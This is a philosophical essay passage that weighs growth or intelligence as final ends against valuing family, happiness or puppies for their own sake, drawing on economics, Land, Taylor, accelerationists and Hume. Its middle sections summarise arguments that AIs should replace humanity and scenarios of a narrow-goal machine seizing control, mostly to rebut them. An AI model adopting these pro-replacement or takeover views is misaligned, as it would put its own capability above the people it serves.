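Higher incomes can lead parents to have fewer children and spend more time on each. Suppose that parents have n children and spend q hours a week on each, so that childcare takes nq hours (ignoring time that children share). Another child adds q hours. Giving every child one more hour adds n hours, which is four in a family with four children but only two in a family with two. As wages rise, parents lose more pay for each hour they take from work, which is a reason to have fewer children. Having fewer children then makes it easier to do more for each. Parents also have more reason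 to invest heavily in a few children if they expect all of them to survive and schooling to raise their earnings. Contraception made it easier to act on these reasons.

Jonathan Guryan, Erik Hurst and Melissa Kearney (2008) found in *Parental Education and Parental Time with Children* that American mothers with a college degree spent about 4.5 hours a week more on childcare than mothers who had not gone beyond high school, although they also did more paid work. They did less housework and had less leisure. This suggests that childcare is not just another chore, because highly paid parents would then be expected to do less of it and pay someone else.

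These parents may enjoy their children's company or may be preparing their children for a competitive world. In *The Rug Rat Race* (2010), Garey Ramey and Valerie Ramey attribute much of the increase since the 1990s in the time American parents spend on childcare to competition for college places. A father who drives his daughter to a violin lesson because it will look good on an application is spending time with her, but competition has partly determined what they do together.

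Some people also have smaller families than they want. In a 2025 UN Population Fund survey of adults in 14 countries, about one in five expected to have fewer children than they would like, and money was the reason people gave most often. But small families are hard to explain as a result of maximising growth, because a country with fewer than one child per woman will soon run short of workers.

### Income and happiness

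In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that richer Americans were happier on average than poorer ones, but that Americans as a whole had not become happier between 1946 and 1970, although their incomes had grown. This is the Easterlin paradox. One explanation is that people judge their income by comparing it with other people's. If a family's happiness depends on having a bigger house than the neighbours, the family is no happier when every house on the street gets bigger.

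Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers replied in 2008 with data from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries were more satisfied with their lives, and that satisfaction tended to rise as countries grew. Stevenson reports the same pattern between countries in surveys from 2019 to 2021, with a correlation of about 0.8. The gain in satisfaction depends on the percentage change in income, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 a year adds about as much satisfaction as going from $50,000 to $100,000.

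Easterlin and his supporters answer that his paradox concerns long-term trends. Happiness falls in recessions and recovers afterwards, which can make growth seem to raise happiness more than it does over several decades. Comparing countries does not settle this, since rich countries also tend to be healthier and better governed. The United States remains a good example of Easterlin's paradox. Stevenson acknowledges that the share of Americans who say they are "very happy" has fallen since the early 1990s. She suggests this is partly because the rich received most of the gains in income, and partly because people became lonelier. Americans spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020, and most of the fall came before the pandemic.

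Researchers have also disagreed about whether extra money stops making people happier above a certain income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that Americans' daily emotions stopped improving at about $75,000 a year. Matthew Killingsworth, who used phones to ask people how they felt at random moments, found no such limit in 2021. In *Income and Emotional Well-Being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Barbara Mellers reanalysed Killingsworth's data and concluded that happiness levels off at around $100,000 only for the least happy fifth of people. For everyone else it keeps rising, and it rises faster among the happiest. The 2010 study had used yes-or-no questions, which were good at detecting misery but poor at distinguishing degrees of happiness.

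This is useful evidence against the idea that extra money stops making people happier once they are rich. But it compares people with different incomes at one time, so it doesn't resolve Easterlin's question about whether everyone becomes happier when all incomes rise.

People also want more than satisfaction. In surveys from 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely than people in rich ones to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that the difference disappeared once they accounted for religion. Stevenson concludes that income alone adds little meaning to people's lives, and that people may lose meaning if earning more leaves them less time for friends, volunteering or church.

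### How far the record carries over

Nobody has run a modern economy purely for growth. If Germans still worked as many hours as they did in 1870, at today's output per hour, they would produce nearly two and a half times as much as they do now, though fatigue would lower the true figure. They gave up that output for evenings, weekends and holidays. Even China, which has grown unusually fast, invests only about 40% of what it produces.

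The Soviet Union under Stalin came closer to maximising growth. In 1929 the government introduced a continuous working week so that factories would never have to stop. It gave different groups of workers different days off, so a husband and wife could easily have no free day in common. People complained about the effect on their families, and machines broke down. Within two years the government began to abandon the system, partly because it had not worked well, and families got a shared day off again. The government also put growth far ahead of consumption, which left the people with the least power little protection. It took grain from the countryside to pay for industry, and millions of people starved in the famine of 1932–33.

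The industrial period has also been short, lasting about ten human generations, whereas farming took thousands of years to replace foraging. Assadi argues that technology has recently changed too fast for competition to select the institutions that suit it best, because conditions change again before those institutions can spread. If progress slowed, selection would have more time. Like Hanson and Bostrom, he also thinks that incomes far above subsistence may be temporary.

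Industrial growth depended on workers, so employers had to pay for skilled ones, and workers could strike for shorter hours. This dependence was never enough by itself, since slave plantations depended on workers too. But where workers also had legal rights and votes, they could turn part of the growth into higher wages and more time at home.

If machines could do all the work, as *Gradual Disempowerment* imagines, rising output would no longer raise wages, and a strike would cost employers nothing. Working hours would no longer measure people's freedom, because someone with nothing to do and no income also works zero hours.

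People might still live very well in a world without work. Stevenson points out that workers on low incomes often gain a sense of purpose when they retire, and that women excluded from most paid work found meaning in their families and communities. But both groups lived on income from someone's work or on payments that voters supported. She therefore treats the distribution of income as the central problem in such a world.

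The horse is a less comforting precedent. American farms and cities had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915, but only about 3 million were left by 1960, after tractors and cars took over their work. Unlike people, horses had no savings or votes to protect them. The United States now has more than 6 million, mostly for sport and recreation, because people with money to spare like them.

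## The case for making growth or intelligence the final end

Some writers think growth or intelligence is the proper final end, and that human tastes either should give way to it or will have to. Most of the horses left in America are there because people like them, but these writers think such preferences should not decide what the future contains.

The strongest version of the argument starts from instrumental convergence, which implies that nearly all agents have reason to want more capability, whereas a liking for puppies is an accident of how our ancestors lived. A mind much more capable than ours would also be better at working out what is worth wanting. And agents that want capability for its own sake never have a reason to stop acquiring it, so they may end up controlling most of the world whether or not anyone else approves. Some writers offer this argument as advice about what to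 value, and others as a prediction about which minds will last.

### Turning shared means into ends

In 2008 a blogger known as Roko proposed that our terminal values should be the things a large majority of possible agents would want as means to other ends. He called these universal instrumental values, and they are close to what the AI researcher Steve Omohundro calls basic drives, such as self-preservation, efficiency, acquiring resources and creativity. Roko thought this would give us a more objective morality than the usual lists of good things. The philosopher William Frankena's list, for example, includes health, happiness, truth and knowledge, but a different kind of mind might care about none of them.

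A reader of Roko's blog objected that agents with opposed aims would not really agree. An agent that wants to maximise suffering and one that wants to maximise pleasure both seek resources, but each would prefer the other to have none. Roko answered that he meant only that each agent, considered alone, would arrive at the same list. But agents that agree in this sense can still fight over the resources they both want.

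In the same year, Yudkowsky replied to Roko that a means loses its point when you separate it from its end. Nearly every agent finds it useful to travel, so by Roko's rule we ought to drive around with no destination. Roko had instead proposed things that people already find appealing, such as creativity, and Yudkowsky suspected that he had no rule for leaving out other useful means. Another reader added that destroying every agent with different aims would help with almost any goal. Someone else pointed out that agents usually have better things to do, because wars use up a lot of resources. That is true, but it implies that killing one's rivals would become a virtue under Roko's rule once it took few enough resources.

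Yudkowsky also objected that Roko's rule counts the same value twice. Suppose chocolate is worth 10 to you, and driving to the shop gives you a 90% chance of getting some. The drive is then worth 9, all of which comes from the chocolate. If you also valued the drive at 9 for its own sake, its total would be 18. You would then drive to the shop rather than eat a free bar on your kitchen table, because the bar is worth only 10.

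Roko's proposal is objective in one respect. Once we fix a list of possible agents and a way of counting them, the number that would want resources is the same whoever counts. But the number of healthy people in a town is objective in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines creatures who care only about whether heaps of pebbles contain a prime number of pebbles. They reject a heap of 91 because 91 is 7 × 13, which is true for everyone but gives no reason to anyone who doesn't care about primes. Similarly, the fact that most agents want something is a reason to value it only for someone who already cares what most agents want. Yudkowsky argues that Roko had not noticed he was relying on this preference, because it was part of the framework he used to judge everything else.

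Roko eventually accepted most of this criticism. He wrote that finding universal values compelling is itself a preference, which people can reject like any other. He had never wanted anyone to build his proposal into a powerful AI, because he thought that would be far too dangerous.

### Land and the will to think

The British philosopher Nick Land goes further than Roko, who wanted people to start treating the basic drives as ends. Land thinks they are the only real ends. Pollack's 2017 blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's statement that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". Hypertrophy means overgrowth. On this account, parental love spread because it kept children alive, and then grew until parents wanted their children to be happy for the children's own sake.

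Pollack thinks this history may well be right, but even if it is, it does not support Land's conclusion. If parental love has grown from a means into an end, then the basic drives are not the only ends. Land could answer that such ends are leftovers that more capable minds will give up, but the history of how parental love arose is not enough to establish that prediction.

Pollack also argues that Land cannot rule out purposes from outside nature, such as one given by God. If we have none, Pollack says, we are free to choose our own goals, and he might choose the health and happiness of human societies, or to love his neighbour. Others are equally free to choose intelligence, but nature does not make it the goal for everyone else.

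Land thinks means are already becoming ends in the economy. Jessica Taylor, formerly of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, explains his view in *Book review: Xenosystems* (2024), about a collection of his blog posts. In his account, people develop tools and markets to serve their own needs, but accumulating resources gradually comes to dominate society, and people's needs become a means of keeping the economy going. Land calls the alternative "monkey business", meaning the competition for status and mates that one would expect from evolved apes. He thinks an economy that existed only to satisfy such needs would be degraded.

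Land's best-known argument concerns what he calls the will to think. It begins with an older thought experiment, in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he opposes murder and can foresee that he would commit it. The story is supposed to show that a mind will protect its present values. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent, but might also change his values in ways he could not predict without the extra intelligence.

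Land then asks whether there is anything we should trust above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. If Gandhi refuses the pill, he puts his present values above better thinking about those values. To defend his refusal, he has to think, and so relies on what he has refused to put first. Land concludes that only those who accept the pill can think their position through consistently. He also expects them to win any conflict with those who refuse.

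The argument has some force for anyone who has changed their mind for good reasons. Most people are glad they no longer have all the values they had at six. Taylor says she would take the pill. She argues that values people have never thought about are too vague to apply to much of the universe, and that people must think more to make them precise.

But Gandhi can refuse one untested pill and still want to think better, because he has more than two choices. As one reader of Taylor's review pointed out, he could look for a way to become more intelligent that was less likely to change what he cares about. He could also first try to work out which changes would count as improvements, or take a small dose and keep a record of his old reasons.

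Relying on thought in an argument also does not make thought the purpose of everything else. You have to breathe to argue, but you can argue without contradiction that some things matter more than breathing. Land's question is about what to trust as a guide to doing the right thing, and a guide is a means. If intelligence is valuable because it helps us find out what is right, then something other than intelligence has to be right, and that could include happiness, play or family life.

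Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a deliberately rude reply, says that a position like Land's "immunizes itself against reasons". This fairly describes the argument about the pill. If Land counts every objection as an act of thinking, and so as a concession to him, no objection could show that he was wrong.

### The cost of keeping a narrow goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published in April 2026, develops Land's view into a testable prediction. Its author accepts that very intelligent minds need not be kind, that they could understand human morality perfectly without caring about it, and that no argument would persuade every possible mind. The author also accepts that a brilliant machine that wanted only paperclips could exist, but denies that realistic training, competition and self-improvement are likely to produce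 one. The author expects minds that last under those conditions to increasingly pursue intelligence itself.

The main reason given is that a narrow goal takes extra work to keep. As the paperclip machine learns more physics, it may come to describe the world in terms that do not include bent wire, and it must keep translating between the new description and the old goal. It must go on wanting paperclips after it discovers that it wants them only because of an accident in its training, and it must refuse changes that would make its motives more adaptive. It also has to compete with machines that pursue capability directly and do not have to do this work.

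The author does not estimate this burden, which may be tiny. A machine that plans to make its paperclips in a billion years has little need to translate anything today, just as Shulman's probes could carry an instruction about happy lives without acting on it. A machine whose goal is intelligence also has a translation problem. It must decide whether a faster copy of itself, or a successor that thinks in a completely different way, counts as more intelligent, and a new theory might change the answer. The author could reply that competition settles this, because the more capable machine wins. But then the machine's goal is really winning, and it will give up intelligence whenever something simpler wins more often.

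The author also infers from human behaviour that goals become more general as minds become more capable. Evolution gave us appetites that helped our ancestors leave descendants, but we have used our intelligence to build monasteries, invent birth control and study abstract mathematics. A desire for status has led some people to build rockets and others to ruin their lives over chess. The author concludes that we should not expect a very intelligent machine to keep a simple target for ever.

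This is good evidence that goals can change a great deal, but not that they move toward intelligence. The chess player who ruins his life is not becoming more capable in general, and neither is the monk or the professor who turns down a better job to live near her grandchildren. Human goals have spread in many directions, and some of the oldest, such as love for one's children, are still among the strongest.

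The author describes lock-in as the crux of the dispute. A machine with a narrow goal might win before competition had time to change it, and then disable every rival. The author answers that even a singleton would have difficult problems to solve, since it would have to repair itself, control its own descendants, and prepare for threats it could not fully predict. This would require intelligence, but the machine would not have to want intelligence for its own sake. A paperclip maker could employ a vast number of clever guards and still value them only as a means of making paperclips. The author adds that a mind able to conquer the world would surely notice that its goal was an accident of training. Perhaps it would, but it would need some further value to treat that as a reason to change the goal.

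The essay treats Yudkowsky's claim that losing even one human value could ruin the future as the most serious objection. It accepts that the exact values of people in this century are fragile, but doubts that only human brains could steer the world towards beauty or understanding. That doubt seems reasonable, but a future rich in beauty and understanding would be good because of those qualities, and the selection argument predicts only a future rich in intelligence.

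Five findings would count against the author's view:

- Increasingly capable models keep exactly the goals they were trained on, even when their picture of the world changes a great deal.
- Systems that can modify themselves protect arbitrary goals and do not drift towards keeping more options open.
- Agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow goals in complex environments.
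- Reflection does not tend to weaken narrow goals in people or machines.
- A singleton makes a narrow goal permanent before selection can act on it.

The author states more clearly than most writers on this subject what would change their mind. Researchers could look for the first three findings in experiments, but the last would come too late to help anyone. Failing to find the first would do little to support the author's case, because a model's goals that changed during training might have changed towards intelligence or towards anything else. A better test would start many systems with different goals, let them learn and compete, and see whether their goals became more alike. It would also have to check whether the systems still pursued capability once it had stopped being useful for anything else.

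One commenter on the essay objected that the prediction was hard to make precise enough to bet on. Another offered ants as a counterexample, since they are extremely successful without being clever. If small programs could replicate using almost no resources and copy useful tricks from each other, a huge number of simple ones might outcompete a few brilliant ones. The author replied that ants are not competing with us for control of the universe, and that if they were, we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. This is probably true of ants, but programs that could change within minutes would be harder to outpace.

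A third reader suspected the author of assuming, without saying so, that it does not matter whether very capable machines have humane goals. The author does not defend that view in the essay, and told other readers that the argument has no implications for how to make AI safe and does not make peaceful coexistence likely. So someone could accept the whole argument and regard it as a warning.

### The obliqueness thesis

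Taylor thinks the orthogonality thesis and Land's alternative are both wrong. Orthogonal lines are at right angles, so the thesis suggests a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where a mind could be at almost any point. Land calls his view diagonal because he thinks goals move towards intelligence as intelligence increases. Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that minds do not divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which don't change.

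Her argument depends on how much calculation consistent preferences require. Suppose someone prefers a spaniel to a poodle, a poodle to a terrier, and a terrier to a spaniel. She owns a spaniel and will pay a pound to exchange her dog for one she prefers. She exchanges the spaniel for a terrier, the terrier for a poodle, and the poodle for a spaniel, so she has a spaniel again but has lost three pounds. Avoiding every such trap takes a great deal of calculation when there are more than a few options. More intelligent agents should therefore have more consistent preferences, so preferences are not independent of intelligence.

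But consistency does not determine what the preferences are. The dog owner could rank the three breeds in any of six orders and still avoid the trap. Taylor therefore rejects Land's view that increasing intelligence leads to a single goal. A mind has to change some of its values as it learns, but others remain open however much it learns.

For example, a person who loves pugs may want fewer of them after learning that some struggle to breathe. If she later learns to build a robot that behaves exactly like a dog, she will have to decide whether it counts as a dog. Her old preference doesn't settle this, because she never had to think about such robots, and knowing more about them may not settle it either. Two equally intelligent people could reasonably choose different answers.

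This seems more plausible than either of the other views, but it does not promise much to people who love their families as they are. Taylor expects a machine with humane values and a paperclip maker to agree about most things for perhaps millions of years. Both would want to turn much of the Earth into computers and send probes to colonise the galaxy. Later they would disagree about whether to build something like a human utopia or enormous paperclip structures, a choice she calls a matter of "luxury consumerism". But that choice would decide what nearly all of the resources were finally for, and anyone who wanted the resources as a means would consider it the most important question.

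Taylor acknowledges that her priorities are unusual. When some friends at Stanford played a game of guessing each other's highest values, most people accepted answers like "my family", but she did not object when someone guessed that hers was computer science. She describes family and puppies as parochial values, and suggests that human influence on the far future may be like the typewriter keyboard layout, which survives because of an early accident. But a preference for thinking is also parochial if few people have it, and her own thesis allows for minds that think very well and still prefer their families.

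### Following the universe or evolution

Effective accelerationists (e/acc) argue from physics that the universe tends to produce civilisations that are better at finding and using free energy, the energy available to do work. They want people to help this process along, which they call following the "will of the universe". The movement's best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who writes online as Beff Jezos. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) quotes him as saying that someone who wants more intelligence in the universe should not stay attached to the human form.

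The physics they draw on includes a result that Gavin Crooks published in the late 1990s. It compares how likely a process is with how likely the same process is in reverse. If the process releases heat Q into surroundings at temperature T, then, roughly,

P(process) / P(reverse process) = exp(Q / kT),

where k is a constant of nature. An egg that falls on the floor releases a little heat when it breaks. On the scale of molecules this is an enormous amount, so eggs break and do not reassemble themselves. Another physicist, Jeremy England, has suggested that matter with a steady supply of energy may tend to settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing it, which might help to explain how life began.

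None of this shows that the universe favours intelligence. The formula compares a process with its own reverse. It does not rank a civilisation above a forest fire, which also releases a great deal of heat. An accelerationist could answer that a civilisation can keep finding new sources of energy long after a fire has burned out. But that argument rests on what civilisations can do if they survive, and the physics no longer gives a reason to want a civilisation.

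The idea of following a law of nature also raises a problem. If the law is strict, nobody can break it, and a government that banned AI would be obeying it as much as Verdon does. If it is only a tendency that people can resist, they need a reason not to resist it. Critics of the movement have imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a patient's cancer because the patient's body would enrich the soil. One defender replied that accelerationists do not approve of everything that happens, and that they oppose diseases that might prevent life from expanding because they want it to expand. This reply is sensible, but it means they are judging what happens in the universe by a value of their own.

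Some accelerationists have also said that we need not worry about machines without consciousness, because evolution would disfavour them. It is unknown whether this is true. The claim would be irrelevant if growth were the only end, since an unconscious civilisation can use just as much energy.

Hanson's view is more modest. Since about 2024 he has argued that modern culture is drifting away from what helps societies survive. When there were many separate cultures, those with harmful customs tended to die out or copy their neighbours. Today's cultures are fewer and more alike, and their customs change quickly, so a harmful custom can spread almost everywhere before anything corrects it. His main example is falling birth rates. He would rather trust a morality that evolved because it helped its followers than folk morality, the moral feelings people happen to have now.

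People who love family life should take his point seriously. If every couple had one child, each generation would be half the size of the last, and after ten generations there would be about one person for every thousand today. A morality can't protect families if nobody is left to practise it. Inherited customs may also contain useful knowledge that nobody can put into words.

But this gives us a reason to keep a morality that can survive, not to adopt whichever one spreads fastest. Two children per couple would be nearly enough to keep the population steady, and a morality that encouraged couples to have eight would not be four times as good. Customs can also last because they benefit the people who enforce them. Slavery, for example, lasted thousands of years, and societies that practised it conquered many others.

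Bostrom gives a more general answer to arguments from success. He observes that if a plague wiped out the mammals, its success would not make it good, just as a paperclip maker's takeover of the galaxy would not make paperclips worth having. An accelerationist who prefers a brilliant civilisation to a world full of bacteria is judging by some standard other than success, and may be right to do so. But then others can also appeal to such a standard to defend happiness or play.

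### Growth for the sake of welfare

Some people who would welcome a future run by AIs value growth only as a means. Total utilitarians, for example, want the largest possible sum of wellbeing across all beings that can feel, and they value growth because it could support more happy beings. They would see no value in a galaxy full of efficient machines that felt nothing, whereas a follower of Land might admire it.

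Matthew Barnett thinks that favouring human values over those of AIs is largely arbitrary. He has also argued that total utilitarians have less reason to fear replacement by AIs than they often suppose. AIs may well be conscious and have their own wishes, and their population could become vastly larger than ours ever could. Humans mostly spend their resources on themselves and their families, and rarely try to maximise total welfare. A future under human control would therefore not obviously contain more welfare than one under AI control.

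Suppose the energy needed to keep one person happy could support 1,000 AIs, each just as happy. Someone who wanted only the most total happiness would give all the energy to the AIs. If the AIs felt nothing, that person would give them energy only for useful work. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AIs can feel, which nobody knows how to establish. It also depends on counting every being's happiness equally, and on treating the creation of a new happy being as equal in value to making an existing one happy.

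A September 2026 commentary in AI Frontiers attacks this kind of impartiality. It treats utilitarians as a greater danger than accelerationists because they are more numerous and sound kinder. It cites Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, who estimates that about 5% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AIs will be fitter, and about 10% because AIs will be morally better. These are one person's estimates, and accepting an outcome in conversation is different from trying to bring it about.

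The commentary's main concern is that utilitarians might replace humanity with AIs, or risk its extinction, to increase total happiness. It also argues that utilitarians, because they are impartial, struggle to defend the special care that parents give their own children. It mentions the physician Paul Farmer, who regarded it as a "failure of empathy" that he loved his daughter more than other people's children. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer admires Farmer. Most parents would probably think that something had gone wrong if Farmer had succeeded in loving all children equally.

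As the commentary acknowledges, utilitarians can reply that children do better when someone loves them in particular, so a world with parental love contains more happiness. That may be true, but it makes the love valuable only as a means to happiness. If machines could bring up happier children without loving any of them more than the rest, a utilitarian would have no reason to prefer families. Defending family life as useful for growth has the same weakness.

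Utilitarians can also propose a compromise. Shulman and Bostrom have discussed a division in which AIs that turn resources into wellbeing very efficiently get 99.99% of everything and humans get the rest. AI Frontiers compares this to keeping people in a terrarium, though the human share would still be large, since a ten-thousandth of the Milky Way's stars is at least 10 million. The more serious objection is that nobody may be able to guarantee the division. Suppose one policy is certain to preserve humanity and produces a total welfare of 1, while another has a 50% chance of ending humanity but produces 1,000 either way. A strict utilitarian would choose the second.

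The commentary recommends replacing utilitarianism with Eigenism, a theory in which each person cares about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. A mother may then care far more about her child than about a stranger, while still caring somewhat about the stranger. This fits how most people behave. It also allows the mother to object to a policy that would replace her child with a thousand happier machines, without having to claim that machines can't be happy.

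The weighting may not protect families when the numbers are very large. If a mother gives a distant AI's happiness a billionth of the weight she gives her child's, then a trillion equally happy AIs count for as much as a thousand of her own children. She could give no weight to beings she has no connection to, but then she would have no reason to help a suffering stranger. She could instead cap the total weight she gives strangers. That would protect her child, but once the cap was reached, one more suffering stranger would make no difference to her.

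## The case that liking something for its own sake needs no further justification

People who want growth or intelligence to be the final end often dismiss a fondness for puppies as arbitrary. One reply is that every justification has to end with something valued for its own sake, and that growth is a stranger thing to value in that way than puppies.

### A conversation about puppies

Anna tells her friend Ben that she hopes the far future will have puppies. Ben asks what they would be for. She says they wouldn't be for anything, and that she just likes puppies. Ben says this is arbitrary, and that a civilisation should put its resources into growth.

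Anna then asks what growth is for. Ben says that a growing civilisation will have more energy and more factories, which it could use to build more ships and settle more stars. These are all still means to something else. If he now says that the stars would supply energy for more growth, his argument is circular. He might say instead that billions of people would live happy and interesting lives there. That is a good answer, but it makes growth a means to those lives, and Anna can ask what happy lives are for. If Ben says that they aren't for anything, he is making the same claim about happiness that Anna made about puppies.

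Ben could also say that he wants growth for its own sake, whatever it leads to. That would be logically consistent, but his preference would then have no further justification either, so he couldn't object to Anna's for lacking one. His preference would also be more surprising than hers, because most people who want growth want it for what it brings.

Someone might easily mistake growth for an end in itself. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky describes instrumental value as a shortcut in planning. Once you know that one thing reliably leads to another, you can aim at the first without working out the consequences every time. The shortcut sometimes fails. For example, you want to get into your car, but not by tearing off the door with a steam shovel. In everyday life people drop a means when it stops serving its end, but Yudkowsky finds that they get confused in abstract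 discussions. Growth serves so many purposes that people seldom need to ask what it is for, and they may eventually forget that it is a means.

### Why the questions have to stop

Suppose you wanted 20 things, each only for the sake of something else. If you started with any of them, asked what it was for, and kept asking the same about each answer, you would name something twice by the twentieth answer. The chain would therefore go in a circle, unless you could keep thinking of new things to want forever.

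A circle of this kind can't make anything in it worth having. Suppose that Ben wants wealth only because it gives him a 90% chance of power, and wants power only because it gives him an 80% chance of more wealth. If W and P are the values of wealth and power to him, then

W = 0.9P and P = 0.8W.

Together these give W = 0.72W, which is true only if W is zero, so he has no reason to want wealth or power. If each step were certain to succeed, W and P could be any number, including zero, so the circle still wouldn't give him a reason. Now suppose he also enjoys being wealthy, and the enjoyment is worth 10 each time. Then W = 10 + 0.9P, which makes wealth worth about 36 and power about 29. Both now have value because they lead to enjoyment, which he wants for its own sake.

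An endless chain of different things is no better. With a 90% chance of success at each step, Ben would have about a half a percent chance of getting through 50 steps, and even then he would only have another thing whose sole use was to get the next.

The argument goes back at least to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he observes that people make bridles for riding, and that cavalrymen ride for the general's victory. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, he says, this would go on forever and our desire would be "empty and vain". He rules out wealth as the highest good because it is merely useful.

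Aristotle describes what would be true if there were a single end, and he later allows that there might be several. He therefore doesn't make the mistake critics have accused him of, which is to conclude that all chains of aims end in the same place because each of them ends somewhere. He also says that we would choose honour, pleasure, reason and the virtues even if nothing came of them, although we choose them for the sake of happiness as well. So one thing can be both an end and a means, as when a father teaches his daughter to swim because he loves teaching her and because he doesn't want her to drown.

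Aristotle, however, would not have accepted "I like puppies" as a sufficient justification. He thought happiness was a lifetime of virtuous activity, and he tried to derive this from what is distinctive about human beings. He had a low opinion of what most people like, and said that those who live for pleasure prefer a life fit for beasts. He thought much more highly of family life. When he said that a happy life must lack nothing, he meant a life shared with parents, children, a wife, friends and fellow citizens.

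Hume, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his second *Enquiry* of 1751, comes closer to Anna's view. If you ask a man why he exercises, he will say that he wants to stay healthy. If you ask why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If you then ask why he hates pain, he can't give a reason, and Hume thinks he doesn't need one. The man might instead say that he needs his health to work, that he works for money, and that money buys pleasure. In this second chain, money has the place that growth has in Ben's argument, and only a miser would treat it as the final reason.

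Hume concludes that we can learn by reason what leads to what, but that some feeling has to make us prefer one outcome to another. A useful thing is one that serves some end, so if we didn't care about the end, we wouldn't care about the thing either. He supports his conclusion with the example of a sapling that outgrows its parent tree and kills it. He says the sapling stands in the same relations to its parent as the emperor Nero did to the mother he murdered, yet we don't blame the sapling. This example is less convincing than the one about exercise, because Nero knew what he was doing and meant to do it, which is surely a relevant difference. Hume's argument about chains of reasons doesn't depend on the sapling example.

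Reason still matters on this view. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) stresses that Hume was not an irrationalist and gave reason a major role in deciding moral principles. In Yudkowsky's penicillin example, the brother needs reason to work out whether the drug will help his sister.

The pleasure Anna gets from puppies can't entirely explain why she likes them. Since Hume's chains end in pleasure and pain, Ben might say that Anna really wants pleasure and that puppies are only a means to it, and sometimes that may be so. But a person who is indifferent to dogs gets no pleasure from a room full of puppies, and Anna enjoys them because she already likes them. The philosopher and bishop Joseph Butler made this point about desires in general in the 1720s.

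Thomas Nagel's 1971 essay "The Absurd" answers the complaint that life is pointless because we do each thing for the sake of another and then die. Nagel argues that chains of justification repeatedly end within life. Nobody needs a further reason to take aspirin for a headache or to see an exhibition by a painter he admires. Some people look for a justification in a larger purpose, such as the progress of history or the advance of science. But one can also ask what the point of that purpose is, and if we can accept the advance of science without a further reason, we could have accepted taking the aspirin without one. A civilisation's growth is another such purpose, so the same argument applies to it.

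Nagel still thinks life is absurd, because we can step back from our concerns and see them as the peculiar habits of one sort of creature, yet we go on taking them seriously. LibreTexts' *Life Absurd? Don't Be Ridiculous*, an essay by the philosopher David Velleman, points out that Nagel appears to contradict himself, because he has denied that the absurdity comes from a lack of justification. The two claims may be compatible. By our ordinary standards the headache justifies the aspirin, but when we step back we can't find anything further that justifies those standards. Even so, stepping back gives no reason to exchange puppies for growth, because from far enough away a species that covers the galaxy with factories looks at least as peculiar as one that keeps dogs.

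### Four complaints in one word

Yudkowsky suggested in 2008 that we call something arbitrary when it lacks a justification we feel it should have. That lack is a fault only if we were right to expect a justification. When Ben calls Anna's liking arbitrary, he could be making any of four complaints.

He could mean that she can't give a further reason for wanting puppies. This is true if she wants them for their own sake, but it is just as true of whatever Ben's own reasons end in. Lacking a further reason would be a serious defect in a means, such as a railway. If a government spends a billion pounds on one and nobody can say what it is for, taxpayers are right to complain.

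He could mean that she likes puppies only because of an accident of history, which is probably true as well. Sea turtles bury their eggs and leave, and if people had evolved from animals like that, they might not find the young of any species appealing. But many of the things people care about most came about by accident. A couple might never have met if one of them had caught an earlier train, and knowing this doesn't make them love their daughter any less. Some philosophers argue that a value's evolutionary origin undermines the claim that it is objectively true, but Anna has only said what she cares about.

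A third possibility is that Ben means an intelligent alien might not care about puppies. Presumably many wouldn't, and they might not want growth for its own sake either, even if most of them wanted some as a means. Anna isn't contradicting them, since she can like puppies without claiming that every mind must. Disagreement matters more when people have to share something. If Anna wants the town to turn a car park into an exercise area for dogs, saying "I like puppies" tells her neighbours what she wants but won't do much to persuade those who dislike dogs. She will have to offer them something in return or appeal to something they also care about.

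Ben could also mean that Anna adopted the value on a whim. Few people come to love dogs that way, but such arbitrariness would be a defect in any value meant to guide a civilisation for a million years. If Anna had tossed a coin to choose between puppies and parakeets, and would happily toss it again tomorrow, nobody should go to much trouble over the result.

A preference for growth could fail this test too. A programmer who told a machine to maximise output because output was the easiest thing to measure would have chosen growth almost on a whim.

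### Explaining a liking and justifying it

Ben may also think he can explain the liking away. In 1943 the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, big eyes and plump cheeks make adults feel protective. Adults who responded to babies this way would have raised more of them, and puppies look enough like babies to produce the same response.

This may well be what causes Anna to like puppies, but it isn't her reason for liking them. She doesn't look at a puppy and calculate that feeling protective will help her to raise more children. Someone who asks why she likes puppies may want to know the cause or the reason, and we could know the cause completely and still not know whether the liking is a good one. Similarly, someone may believe that 7 × 13 = 91 because a strict teacher made him learn it, but the teacher's strictness has no bearing on whether the answer is right.

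An explanation can matter when it uncovers a mistake. Suppose Anna is fond of a particular dog because it always seems to be smiling, and a vet tells her it is panting because it is too hot. She should stop thinking of it as cheerful and move it into the shade. But Lorenz's theory doesn't correct any belief her liking depends on.

There may be an equally good explanation of why some people find growth attractive for its own sake. Families who stored more food than they seemed to need would have survived bad winters, and their descendants may have inherited a taste for accumulation. If such an explanation were enough to discredit a value, Ben would have to give up his own value as well as reject hers.

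### Standards that not every mind shares

Yudkowsky has developed this defence in more detail than most. He begins by arguing that a mind is a physical system that turns what it hears into beliefs and actions, so for any argument, someone could in principle build a mind that hears it and remains unmoved. For example, it is easy to program a computer to print "2 + 2 = 5", and no proof will change what it prints. No argument for happiness, puppies or growth will therefore persuade every possible mind. But no argument in arithmetic will either, and people don't usually conclude that arithmetic is arbitrary.

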